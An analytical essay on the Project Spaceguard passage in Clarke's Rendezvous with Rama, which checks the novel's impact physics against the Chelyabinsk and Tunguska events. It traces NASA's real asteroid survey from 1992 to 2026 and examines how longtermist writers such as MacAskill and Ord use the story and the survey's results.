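# Spaceguard in Arthur C. Clarke's Rendezvous with Rama as a parable of preparing for catastrophe

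## The disaster and the warning system in Clarke's 1973 novel

*Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) is a science fiction novel by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke. Most of it follows a spaceship's crew as they explore the inside of an enormous alien craft. People who study catastrophes are more interested in an earlier passage of about five hundred words, in which a meteorite destroys part of northern Italy and the world responds by building Project Spaceguard, a permanent watch for anything else that might hit the Earth. Astronomers borrowed the name in 1992 for a proposed search for dangerous asteroids. Writers on human extinction, above all the philosopher William MacAskill, now cite the story and the search together as evidence that humanity can prevent its worst disasters.

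### What happens in the novel

The first chapter, titled *Spaceguard* in the US edition text that BingeBooks reprints, begins with two real events. On 30 June 1908 an object exploded over Siberia, near the Tunguska river, and Clarke remarks that Moscow escaped by three hours and four thousand kilometres. On 12 February 1947 another came down less than four hundred kilometres from Vladivostok. Both struck wilderness, but by the late twenty-first century in the novel, people live everywhere and no wilderness remains.

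At 09:46 GMT on 11 September 2077 (a date Clarke chose 28 years before the 2001 attacks), a fireball visible across most of Europe appears in the eastern sky and within seconds is brighter than the Sun. It starts to break up somewhere above Austria, and the concussions permanently damage the hearing of more than a million people. Then a thousand tons of rock and metal hit the plains of northern Italy at fifty kilometres a second, destroying Padua and Verona. The Adriatic pours inland and Venice sinks permanently. Six hundred thousand people die and the damage exceeds a trillion dollars. Clarke calls the loss to art, history and science "beyond all computation".

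People reason that another such disaster might not happen for a thousand years, but might also happen tomorrow and be worse. They resolve that "there would be no next time." A century earlier, at about the time Clarke was writing, a poorer world had wasted a fortune trying to shoot down its own missiles. The effort never succeeded, but the skills survived, and Project Spaceguard puts them to better use. MacAskill's retelling credits "the government of Earth" with the decision. Clarke's chapter mentions no government, treaty or budget, only that mankind reacts with determination and unity.

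By 2130 radars on Mars are finding a dozen new asteroids a day. (Clarke (1998), in *Spaceguard Revisited*, recalled running a radar blind-landing system as an air force officer.) Computers calculate and store each orbit, and the catalogue has reached half a million objects. Most are little more than boulders, and nearly all orbit beyond Mars. Spaceguard tracks only the few that come far enough inward to threaten the Earth, and Clarke adds that not one in a thousand of these will ever pass within a million kilometres of us. Astronomers now call such bodies near-Earth objects, defined by convention as asteroids and comets whose closest approach to the Sun is less than 1.3 times the Earth's average distance from it.

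Clarke promises that no dangerous meteorite will again get through the Earth's defences, but the opening chapters explain only how Spaceguard would detect one, not how anyone would stop it. He took up that problem twenty years later in another novel, *The Hammer of God*, where the answer is to meet the asteroid early and nudge it with a modest rocket.

Spaceguard instead finds Rama. In 2131 its radars detect an object outside the orbit of Jupiter, apparently forty kilometres wide and moving too fast for the Sun ever to hold it. The follow-up is rather poor. The big telescopes are busy with other work for months, and an astronomer finally gets fifteen minutes on one only because a fifty-cent capacitor has failed. He discovers that the object spins once every four minutes. A space council then approves a probe by a single vote. Its chairman opposes the probe because he thinks chasing asteroids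 is foolish, and he loses because three scientific rivals who privately agree with him on this disagree with him about the Big Bang. In the third chapter, the probe's pictures show a perfect cylinder fifty kilometres long, too light to be solid. The only ship able to reach it is *Endeavour*, which has been checking and placing asteroid warning beacons. Spaceguard thus justifies its existence about fifty years after its founding, in a way that none of its designers could have anticipated.

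### The story as a sequence

In the novel, humanity survives a disaster, and people agree that there must not be a second. They set up a watch that continues for decades after the shock has worn off and eventually detects something valuable that nobody had planned for.

Clarke supports some of these steps much more than others. The disaster is the main reason people build Spaceguard, but not the only one. The near misses of 1908 and 1947 led to nothing because, Clarke explains, people then could do nothing to protect themselves. By 2077 they can, because missile engineers have left them the means. Had the disaster come before those skills existed, it would presumably have caused grief but not led to Spaceguard.

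The agreement to build Spaceguard is the least developed part of the story. Clarke asserts a unity "that no earlier age could have shown" without explaining it, and two chapters later his scientists are squabbling over a single probe. This may be consistent if people unite only after a catastrophe, but then the story is less reassuring about disasters that have not happened yet.

The discovery of Rama serves the plot well but is a weak argument for Spaceguard, because nobody deciding in 2077 whether to pay for the system could have counted an alien spaceship among its benefits. The discovery also obscures the fact that a watch for events that happen once in a thousand years will usually have no results to report. The opening chapters mention no meteorite that Spaceguard stopped, and if impacts are as rare as Clarke's characters suppose, fifty years without one would be expected with or without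 the system.

### Whether the rock was big enough

Clarke gives a mass and a speed, so anyone can check the disaster. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. Taking his tons as metric:

½ × 10⁶ kg × (5 × 10⁴ m/s)² = 1.25 × 10¹⁵ joules

A kiloton of TNT is about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so the impact energy was roughly 300 kilotons, the yield of a large nuclear warhead. The rock would have been between six and nine metres across, depending on whether it was mostly iron or mostly stone.

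A more energetic asteroid, about 19 metres wide, exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013. In *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, Brown, Assink and colleagues used seismic waves, low-frequency sound, US government sensors and video recordings to estimate its energy at about 500 kilotons, give or take 100. Physics Today's *Chelyabinsk meteor bigger than thought* (2013) gives its mass as 12,000 to 13,000 tonnes, about twelve times that of Clarke's rock. It was travelling less than half as fast. The explosion broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people but killed nobody, in a region of more than a million inhabitants.

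The main reason is height. The Chelyabinsk object released its energy most intensely about 30 kilometres up, in an airburst, an explosion in the atmosphere that leaves little to hit the ground. The pressure on the front of a falling rock is roughly the density of the air times the square of the speed, and Brown and colleagues report that this one broke up most severely at between 1 and 5 megapascals. At Clarke's fifty kilometres a second, a rock meets 5 megapascals at an altitude of around 45 kilometres. A stone of similar strength would therefore have burst higher than the Chelyabinsk one, and with less energy, so the damage in Italy would have been mostly broken windows. Solid iron would hold together for longer, but Clarke's meteorite is already breaking up over Austria. The deafness is also doubtful, because the blast in Chelyabinsk reached about 3 kilopascals and eardrums generally rupture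 at ten times that pressure.

Even on the generous assumption that the thousand tons are only what was left after the break-up, and that they reach the ground at full speed, they would release about 0.3 megatons. A nuclear weapon of that size flattens ordinary houses out to about five kilometres at best. Padua and Verona are some 70 kilometres apart, and Venice is further east. The reach of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so a strike midway between Padua and Verona would need seven times the reach, and about 340 times the energy, or around 100 megatons, to flatten both. At Clarke's speed, a stone with that much energy would be about 60 metres across and weigh some 340,000 tonnes.

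Clarke's own first paragraph contains a better candidate, the 1908 Tunguska explosion. Brown and colleagues estimate its energy at 3 to 15 megatons, ten to fifty times that of the rock that destroys northern Italy in the novel.

The timing also suggests that Clarke imagined a plausible disaster but made the rock too small. Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to twenty years of recorded airbursts. It gives the number of objects that strike the Earth each year with an energy of at least E kilotons as 3.31 × E^−0.68. For Clarke's 300 kilotons, this comes to one about every fifteen years, nearly all of them harmless. For 100 megatons, it comes to one roughly every 750 years, which is close to the thousand years that Clarke's characters have in mind. However, the curve rests on few large events, and 100 megatons is far beyond any of them.

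Every step of the story still works once the missing mass is added, and the correction makes Project Spaceguard more plausible. If nine-metre rocks could level cities, the project would be close to hopeless. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate of around 20 million near-Earth asteroids. By 2013, telescopes had found only about 500 that were 10 to 20 metres across. At a dozen discoveries a day, the radars on Mars would need more than four thousand years to list 20 million. A watch is practical only because the objects that can do what Clarke describes are larger, and therefore much rarer and easier to see.

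A real fireball may have inspired Clarke, though he was later "not sure" that it had. On 10 August 1972, less than a year before the novel came out, a meteor crossed the sky from Utah to Alberta in broad daylight and went back out into space. NASA's *Earthgrazer* (2009) likens it to a stone skipping off a lake. In 1998 Clarke said that it had come within 58 kilometres of the ground and that on a slightly different path it might have done to an American city what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

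The brightness of the August 1972 fireball suggested a mass of about a thousand tonnes, the same figure as in the novel. At its speed of some 15 kilometres a second, an object of that mass would have carried about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Caulk, in *Mass of the grazing fireball of August 1972*, argued from its motion that the true mass was a thousand times less, or about one tonne. Space.com's *On this day in space! Aug. 10, 1972* gives a width of 10 to 45 feet, which is hard to reconcile with so small a mass. There is no evidence that Clarke knew of the thousand-tonne estimate when he wrote the novel.

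### A local disaster

Even with a larger rock, the Italian impact is a small event by the standards of the people who now cite it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by whether they threaten part of humanity (local) or all of it (global), and by whether survivors could rebuild or cope (endurable) or not (terminal). Under this scheme, the 2077 impact is a local disaster that is terminal for Padua and Verona.

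In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They deliberately leave the range between these vague, and Clarke's figures fall inside it. But 600,000 deaths is far below 10 million, and Baum (2009), in a review of the book, takes the higher pair of numbers as the threshold. I think most readers would agree that the geography rules out a global catastrophe, because one region is in ruins while people elsewhere watch the sunsets.

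Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Philosophers still debate the exact wording. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, for example, whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Clarke's disaster doesn't meet any of these definitions. He describes the loss to art and history as permanent and shared by the whole human race, but it doesn't cripple humanity. Fifty years later, people have radars on Mars and ambassadors from Mercury and Triton.

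The difference in scale matters because Clarke's survivors learn from being hit, whereas with existential risks, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to build their Spaceguard before the first such disaster. He allows that asteroids are easier in one respect, because smaller impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a species-destroying one, but he says that most other serious existential risks have no precedent.

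## How astronomers took up the name and what their search has found

The real search grew out of a 1980 paper in which the physicist Luis Alvarez and several colleagues proposed that an asteroid or comet had struck the Earth some 65 million years ago and that the resulting dust killed the dinosaurs. As NASA later acknowledged, the astronomer Fletcher Watson had already published a rough rate of impacts in 1941, based on the only three Earth-approaching asteroids then known, but few scientists gave the danger much thought. They did after Alvarez's paper, and NASA held its first workshop on the subject in Colorado in 1981.

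Politicians became involved after asteroid 1989FC passed close to the Earth in 1989. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, took the matter to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In September 1990 the House told NASA to run two studies, one on finding such asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. The committee conceded that a large impact was extremely unlikely, but wrote, "We have the technology to detect such asteroids and to prevent their collision". In Clarke's novel, people also act once they have the means, but only after an impact has killed 600,000 people.

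### The 1992 report

The group that NASA assembled for the first study had 24 members from four continents and met three times in California between June and November 1991. Its findings appeared in January 1992 as NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, which lists the astronomer David Morrison as author. The group wrote that it was "borrowing the name" from the similar project in *Rendezvous with Rama*, and Clarke gave his permission.

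The members concentrated on asteroids more than a kilometre wide. They reasoned that above a threshold somewhere between one and two kilometres, an asteroid would throw up enough dust on impact to cool the whole planet and ruin harvests, while a smaller one would do only local damage. They believed that about 2,000 asteroids above a kilometre crossed the Earth's orbit and that astronomers knew fewer than 10 percent of them. An asteroid of that size would hit less than once every 100,000 years. At the rate astronomers were then finding them, a nearly complete list would have taken centuries.

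Their method was to catalogue asteroids rather than watch for one about to hit. A telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times, software picks out the points that move against the stars, and further observations establish each orbit. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth will typically pass fairly near it hundreds of times first, so a survey that covers enough sky for long enough should find nearly all the big ones decades before impact. Clarke's system searches by radar, but the workshop ruled that out because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the survey had to detect a one-kilometre asteroid 200 million kilometres away. It kept radar for refining the orbits of asteroids that telescopes had already found.

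The plan called for six new telescopes with mirrors two to three metres across, covering 6,000 square degrees a month, about a seventh of the sky. In the group's simulations, this network had found 91 percent of hazardous asteroids over a kilometre across after 25 years. Construction would cost about $50 million. The running cost is less clear, because NASA printed $8–10 million a year in one part of the final chapter and $10–15 million in another. The individual items (six observatories, a coordinating centre and follow-up observations) add up to $13–16 million, so the higher range is probably the better guide.

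The plan was weak on long-period comets, which take more than 20 years to orbit the Sun and often arrive from the outer solar system for the first time. Nobody can list them in advance. The workshop thought they might account for a quarter of the most energetic impacts, but in its simulations the basic survey gave at least three months' warning for only 35 percent of comets over a kilometre wide. Scanning the entire dark sky raised this to 77 percent. The executive summary gives a more optimistic figure of about a year's notice for most incoming comets. The plan was also weak on small asteroids, since after 25 years the survey would have listed only about a tenth of the objects between 100 metres and a kilometre wide.

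### Jupiter and the goal of 1998

Hardly anyone wanted to fund the search. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, a statement to the House science committee, Morrison (2002) recalled "very little recognition or support outside this committee" ten years earlier. Journalists tended to treat the subject as a joke. Astronomers called this the giggle factor and worried about it at a meeting on impact hazards in January 1993. Within weeks, three people who had attended the meeting discovered Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9.

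The comet had already broken into pieces, and in July 1994 they hit Jupiter one after another. One left a dark mark about as wide as the Earth. David Levy, one of the comet's discoverers, later said that the giggle factor disappeared after that. The House science committee reacted within the week by asking for a plan to catalogue, as far as practicable within ten years, every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. In August, NASA appointed a committee under Eugene Shoemaker, another of the discoverers.

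Funding came much more slowly. Shoemaker's committee reported in 1995, and Morrison (2000), in *NEO News*, recalled that NASA "effectively rejected" its recommendations in the covering letter to Congress. In March 1996 Shoemaker and others set up the Spaceguard Foundation in Rome, a private body that helps volunteer observatories around the world coordinate their follow-up observations. Similar groups in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere also took the name, mostly without a formal tie to NASA's programme.

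On 21 May 1998 Carl Pilcher, NASA's witness at a House hearing, said that the agency was committed to cataloguing 90 percent of near-Earth objects over a kilometre within ten years. The commitment came around the time of a false alarm. A first calculation had suggested that asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, and astronomers withdrew the warning a day later after finding the object on old photographs.

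NASA itself adopted this target in 1998, and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman described it that way three weeks after that year's hearing (Chapman, 1998, in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*). Many later accounts say that Congress ordered it. Charles Bolden, then head of NASA, told a House hearing in 2013 that Congress had set the task in 1998 (Bolden, in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*). Reuters gave the same year, and others trace the mandate to the 1992 report. The documents of the time don't quite support any of these accounts. The House asked for studies in 1990 and its science committee asked for a plan in 1994, but Congress didn't write a completeness target into law until December 2005, and that target was for smaller objects.

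### A cheaper search than the one proposed

NASA never built the six telescopes. Chapman told the House subcommittee that the agency would pay to upgrade four existing American surveys but explicitly would not support any new telescope. He wanted at least one more two-metre telescope or about six of the US Air Force's one-metre telescopes. NASA did raise the search budget to about $3.5 million a year, by Morrison's recollection, roughly a quarter of what the 1992 plan would have cost to run.

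LINEAR, one of the four surveys, found 132 of the 182 large asteroids discovered between January 1998 and June 2000. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran it using military telescopes. Clarke was wrong about radar, but his guess that military engineers would supply the means has held up rather well.

By then the catalogue held 410 large asteroids. Whether that was good progress depended on how many existed, and the estimate had just collapsed. When NASA (1998) announced its new Near-Earth Object Program Office in July 1998, it still spoke of 2,000. Two years later, Morrison was working with a new estimate of 900. The same 410 asteroids are 21 percent of the first figure and 46 percent of the second. (The size is itself an estimate. Telescopes measure brightness, and astronomers count an asteroid as a kilometre wide if it is brighter than a set level, so they can mistake a large dark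 one for a smaller bright one.)

Alan Harris, a member of Shoemaker's committee, thought in 2000 that the search would still miss its deadline badly. He assumed that discoveries in any year are proportional to the number of asteroids left to find. A year earlier there had been 900 − 350 = 550 left, and the surveys had since found 90 of them, so he divided 550 by 90 to get the time constant of the decline. He wrote 8 years and concluded that the search would reach 90 percent around 2015. But 550 divided by 90 is 6.1. With that figure, the time needed to go from 550 undiscovered asteroids to 90 is

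6.1 × ln(550/90) ≈ 11 years

which points to 2010. Harris also warned that the real curve flattens faster than this simple one, since the last asteroids are the hardest to find. Better telescopes seem to have made up for it. In 2011 Amy Mainzer, an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, announced that the surveys had found 93 percent of about 1,000 large objects, and in 2013 Bolden put the figure at 95 percent. None of the known ones threatens the Earth in the foreseeable future.

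NASA had set itself a deadline of the end of 2008, so the search was a few years late at most. It succeeded with smaller telescopes than the workshop had thought necessary, partly because there turned out to be half as many asteroids as the workshop had expected.

### The law of 2005

Success with the largest asteroids raised the question of how small an object to search for. At a hearing in October 2002, Morrison proposed extending the search to objects that could kill millions of people. NASA's associate administrator, Edward Weiler, called a wider search premature and said NASA should have no part in one that used ground-based telescopes. The committee disagreed, and the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that its bill set the threshold at 100 metres and would have authorised $20 million a year for two years.

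The final law settled on 140 metres. According to the text on govinfo, NASA was to aim for 90 percent completeness within 15 years of 30 December 2005. But Clark (2010), in *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*, reported the National Research Council's finding that the administration had not requested money for the survey and Congress had not appropriated any. The deadline passed at the end of 2020, and two years later Congress formally found that NASA had not met the goal, in a note now attached to *51 U.S.C. Chapter 709*.

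The smaller target is much harder because small asteroids are far more numerous and each reflects less light. NASA estimates that there are about 25,000 asteroids of 140 metres or more. An asteroid one-seventh as wide as another reflects about one-fiftieth as much light, so a given telescope can detect it only when it is much closer.

### The search in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). They had found 2,698 since January, or about eight a day. Clarke's radars find a dozen a day, but most of those stay beyond Mars. The year's total was a few hundred below that for 2025, and the rate was well below the thousand a month that the 1992 workshop had expected from its six telescopes.

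Astronomers have found nearly all near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre, with perhaps fifty still missing. NASA estimated in 2025 that a little under half of those 140 metres or larger had been found. *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a lower figure of 30 percent for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres.

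Two new instruments should change this. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun its long survey of the southern sky and should find millions of asteroids, most of them far from the Earth, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. The title says "accidentally" because astronomers built Rubin mainly for other purposes, but they have long counted on it to find near-Earth objects too. At the 2002 hearing, the astronomer Joseph Burns said that the planned telescope could find 90 percent of those down to 300 metres. ESA's yearly totals do not yet show Rubin's effect.

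NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that NASA designed for the 140-metre goal. It will detect asteroids' heat instead of reflected sunlight, which will make dark ones easier to spot and improve size estimates. The 1992 workshop considered infrared but decided that a search for one-kilometre objects did not need anything so expensive. In 2022 NASA committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028, and it was still assembling the spacecraft in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). The mission costs over twenty times the original plan's construction budget, without adjusting for inflation.

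Radar capacity, by contrast, has declined. The workshop had relied on dishes in Puerto Rico and California to refine orbits. Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, stopped work in 2020 after a cable failed, and in November 2026 the main Californian dish was under maintenance, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). Radar observations can be decisive, as in March 2021, when they ruled out the last possible impacts by the asteroid Apophis, including one in 2068.

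Asteroid 2024 YR4 showed how much an accurate orbit matters. A telescope in Chile found it in late December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Early estimates made it 40 to 90 metres wide, and by February 2025 astronomers gave it about a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size. Within days the figure fell almost to zero. The odds usually rise and then fall like this in such alarms. Early observations leave a long band of possible positions on the date in question, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. As new observations shorten the band, the Earth takes up a larger share and the odds rise, until the band no longer includes the Earth and the odds fall almost to zero.

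The size of 2024 YR4 is more troubling than the odds were. A stone about 60 metres wide, travelling at the speed Clarke described, is roughly what it would take to destroy Padua and Verona. Neither the 1998 goal nor the 2005 law covers anything that small. The real search has thus been most successful at finding objects that would cause far worse disasters than the one in the novel, and it could still miss one like Clarke's. In *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), astronomers who spoke to ABC News called for more telescopes and warned that "People will be hurt and killed" without vigilance.

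Engineers have also begun testing deflection. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a body 151 metres wide that orbits the asteroid Didymos, and shortened its orbital period by about 33 minutes. ESA's Hera probe arrived in November 2026 and photographed a crater spanning the full width of Dimorphos. But the test required knowing the target years in advance. The astronomer Michael A'Hearn told Congress in 2013 that even a typical small mission takes four years from approval to launch.

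### Clarke's second version of the story

Clarke followed this work closely and was delighted by the title of the 1992 report. When *TIME* magazine asked him for a short story that year, he wrote about Spaceguard again in *The Hammer of God*, which appeared in October. He expanded the story into a novel in 1993.

The story gives Spaceguard a new origin that doesn't require the destruction of a city. NASA starts it at the end of the twentieth century as a modest survey, with a worldwide network of telescopes, many operated by skilled amateurs, and a budget that seldom exceeds $10 million a year. A fireball in 2079 lands harmlessly in the mid-Atlantic and merely adds to the project's prestige. The $10 million matches the running cost in the workshop's executive summary, and Clarke may well have taken it from there.

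The politics are less flattering than in *Rendezvous with Rama*. When Spaceguard's supporters ask for billions to build ships that could deflect an asteroid, a senator twice blocks the funding because he would rather rebuild California after an earthquake. A brilliant physicist from Mars argues the case and impresses him but does not change his mind. When the physicist dies in an accident, the senator is deeply moved and approves the ships. They are ready when an asteroid more than a kilometre long appears on course for Earth.

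In August 1994, a month after the Jupiter impact, Clarke wrote in the *New York Times* that his fictional project had "now begun in reality", provided that Congress approved the search. Clarke (1994), in *Killer Comets Are Out There. Now What?*, said that the comet had prompted the proposal, but that the proposal was really the result of NASA's workshop. He thought the cost would be negligible next to most defence budgets. In February 2005, Clarke (2005), in *Arthur C. Clarke on the Tsunami*, called the searches "woefully underfunded" and complained that some of them depended on private money. The law passed ten months later did little to change this.

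His second version is much closer to what happened. In the 1973 novel, people build Project Spaceguard because northern Italy is in ruins. In reality, no city had been destroyed when the plan and its name appeared in January 1992, more than a year before anyone saw Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 and two and a half years before it hit Jupiter. A scientific theory and a harmless near miss had prompted the plan, but they did not get the survey funded. Even after the Jupiter impact, which killed no one, NASA took nearly four years to make a firm commitment.

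## How writers on existential risk use the story

Clarke's story entered the literature on existential risk mainly through one writer. MacAskill (2022), in *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, quotes five paragraphs of the novel, from the fireball to the vow that there would be no next time, and then turns to NASA. He adapted the article from *What We Owe the Future*, his book in defence of longtermism, the view that we should be especially concerned to make the far future go well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

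1. Asteroids were a real danger, and one had probably killed the dinosaurs.
2. Scientists warned about them for years and few people listened.
3. People began to pay attention when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994 and when two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in 1998.
4. For a few hundred million dollars, astronomers then found 93 percent of the asteroids over a kilometre wide and more than 98 percent of those over ten kilometres.
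5. Had they found one on course for the Earth, people could have spent enormous sums on deflecting it and on stockpiling food.

He concludes that "we have what it takes to manage risks to the extinction of humanity". He has in mind engineered pathogens, advanced AI and nuclear war, all of which he considers much greater risks than asteroids. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), discusses estimates by Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century: about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI.

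None of MacAskill's premises depends on the novel. Clarke's passage makes an impact vivid, but because it is fiction, it can't show how people would respond to one. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's book, Wolfendale objects to this way of opening a chapter. MacAskill introduces several topics with historical episodes, including Spaceguard, and Wolfendale thinks these create a feeling that the future is "equally legible". Asteroids are a particularly awkward example because their future really is legible. Ord says that once astronomers have an asteroid's orbit, they need only high school physics to work out when it will arrive.

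A good story can also mislead people about which dangers are likely. Bostrom calls this the good-story bias and advises readers to give more credence to boring disasters and less to dramatic ones. He rated asteroid and comet impacts "a very low probability risk". Supervolcanoes may be an example of this bias. Ord puts the existential risk from them at 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets, yet far fewer people worry about them. Wiblin suggested in the interview that a volcano makes a worse film because nobody can fly out to intercept it.

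### Who cites the novel and who cites the search

Few other writers in the field seem to cite the novel, and there is little sign that more have done so since 2022. They cite the real search for asteroids instead. MacAskill's own academic version of the argument also uses only the real search. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call asteroid detection a "relatively robust example" of something people can do now to reduce the risk of extinction.

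When Ord discusses asteroids with Wiblin and colleagues, he tells the history without mentioning Clarke. He brings up the two films and the comet, and calls the search "a real success story". But when Koehler asks whether people could repeat that success for other risks, Ord is "not that optimistic", partly because he thinks the astronomers were lucky with their timing.

Some writers choose other fiction. In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022), who argues for a much larger defence against big impacts, gives a 1953 episode of *Adventures of Superman* as the earliest case he knows of someone preventing an impact. Superman first deflects the asteroid and then destroys it with a nuclear device. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) credit speculative fiction with drawing attention to long-term dangers and with influencing many of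 the scholars personally. They list Clarke with William Gibson and David Brin. They trace an early idea of planetary defence to Lord Byron, who wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at a comet.

The field also had a more direct source than Clarke. In July 2008 Morrison, the astronomer behind the 1992 report, presented the Spaceguard Survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, according to Reason's *It Came From Outer Space*.

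Readers outside the field have drawn a different moral. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Asteroid Day* (2016) quotes the same opening as "an optimistic scenario" in which a disaster pushes people into space. Clarke's reading was closer to MacAskill's. In Times Higher Education's *The risk of raining stones*, he recalled arguing in the novel that we should set up search systems as soon as the technology permitted. His characters are slower, having had the missile engineers' skills for a century when the meteorite hits Italy.

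### What it means to lower the risk

MacAskill writes that before the search, the estimated risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact was around 1 in 200 million per year, and that we now know it is less than 1 in 15 billion, "one hundred times lower". The two figures differ by a factor of 75. The hundred probably comes from Ord's estimates, which Newberry (2021) reports in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* For asteroids at least ten kilometres wide, Ord puts the chance of an impact at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and 1 in 150 million in the next one. For asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, it falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000.

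The search did not move any asteroids. It showed that the ones astronomers had found would miss, so the danger that remains comes from the ones they haven't found. A rough check gives nearly the same answer as Ord. If astronomers have found 95 percent of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, and none of these will hit, about 5 percent of the original risk is left:

1/5,000 × 0.05 = 1/100,000

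But the search could have found an asteroid on course to hit within the century. Before anyone looked, the chance of that was about 1 in 5,300 (95 percent of 1 in 5,000). Finding one would have raised the estimated risk to nearly 100 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average out to the original risk of 1 in 5,000. Looking for asteroids does not, on average, make an impact less likely, so it makes people safer only if they can do something about an asteroid they find.

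Estimates of expected deaths can mislead in the same way. The charity evaluator GiveWell noted in 2013 that NASA's estimate as of 2008 was an average of about 150 deaths a year from asteroids, and that the National Research Council's 2010 estimate was 91. The estimate fell mostly because astronomers had learned that the earlier average was too high for the asteroids that actually exist, not because they had saved 59 people a year.

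This changes how impressive MacAskill's hundredfold reduction is. In their academic paper, Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide would have a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, someone deciding whether to fund the search could have expected it to reduce the risk of extinction from such asteroids by 5 percent, which is far less than 99 percent. In absolute terms the reduction is

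1/1,500,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 3 billion

Both figures can be correct. The 99 percent describes what we learned from a search whose results happened to be good, and the 5 percent describes the protection people could expect to buy before the search began.

Even 5 percent may be hard to achieve by deflection alone. Ord was surprised to learn, while writing his book, that none of the known methods would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre wide, so changing its course is about a thousand times harder. Chapman said in a talk on the Southwest Research Institute's website that there was little anyone could do about an object that size. Marks disagrees, and cites a calculation by Lubin and Cohen that existing technology could stop a ten-kilometre object even at short notice, if people prepared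 for it. Greaves and MacAskill's 5 percent also covers bunkers and food stockpiles.

The hundredfold reduction also leaves out comets. Ord says that comets ten kilometres wide are about as likely as asteroids of that size to hit the Earth in an average century, and the search has done little about them. If so, the search has roughly halved the combined chance of an impact that large, from about 2 in 1.5 million per century to slightly over 1 in 1.5 million. Marks is particularly worried about this remaining danger. An extinction-sized object might be undetectable until it is about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and might then reach us in less than a year, much less time than it would take to build an interceptor. He wants nuclear devices kept ready to launch.

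### Newberry's calculation

Newberry set out to estimate how cost-effective the search had been, updating Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate of the cost of detecting and deflecting dangerous asteroids. He also wanted to challenge the common doubt that anything we do today could predictably affect the distant future. One version of this doubt, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, holds that the expected effects of our choices fade so quickly that the near-term effects usually matter most. Their main counterexample is extinction, because its effects never fade.

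The method is to divide the cost of the search by the number of lives it could be expected to save. That number is the chance of an impact, times the deaths it would cause, times the chance that advance warning would avert them. For asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, this gives

$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $31,600 per life

The chance of an impact is the best supported of these numbers. In 1994 the astronomers Sagan and Ostro likewise put the risk of a civilisation-disrupting impact at one in a few thousand per century. The death toll is based on a population of 7.5 billion and NASA's 1992 estimate that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity.

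Newberry used 1 in 20 as a placeholder rather than a proper estimate, partly because nobody has ever averted an impact and partly because publishing details about deflection could be dangerous. Sagan and Ostro had warned that any method of deflecting a large object could also do great damage to the Earth, since it could be used to push an asteroid towards us. Newberry's formula has no term for this danger. Ord's recommendations, listed on the EA Forum, include research on deflecting objects over a kilometre wide, perhaps restricted to methods that nobody could use as weapons.

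The cost per life depends heavily on both the placeholder of 1 in 20 and the total spending. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests following Matheny in assuming that defence would work half the time. Putting one-half into Newberry's formula lowers the cost to about $3,160 per life. Greaves and MacAskill count only the $71 million spent by 2012, which gives about $3,700 per life with the original 1 in 20. The $71 million may be the fairer figure for large asteroids, because by that year astronomers had found over 90 percent of those wider than a kilometre. MacAskill's "few hundreds of millions" lies between $71 million and $600 million, and is close to the $300 million that the Spaceguard team expected its survey to cost over 30 years, according to Sagan and Ostro.

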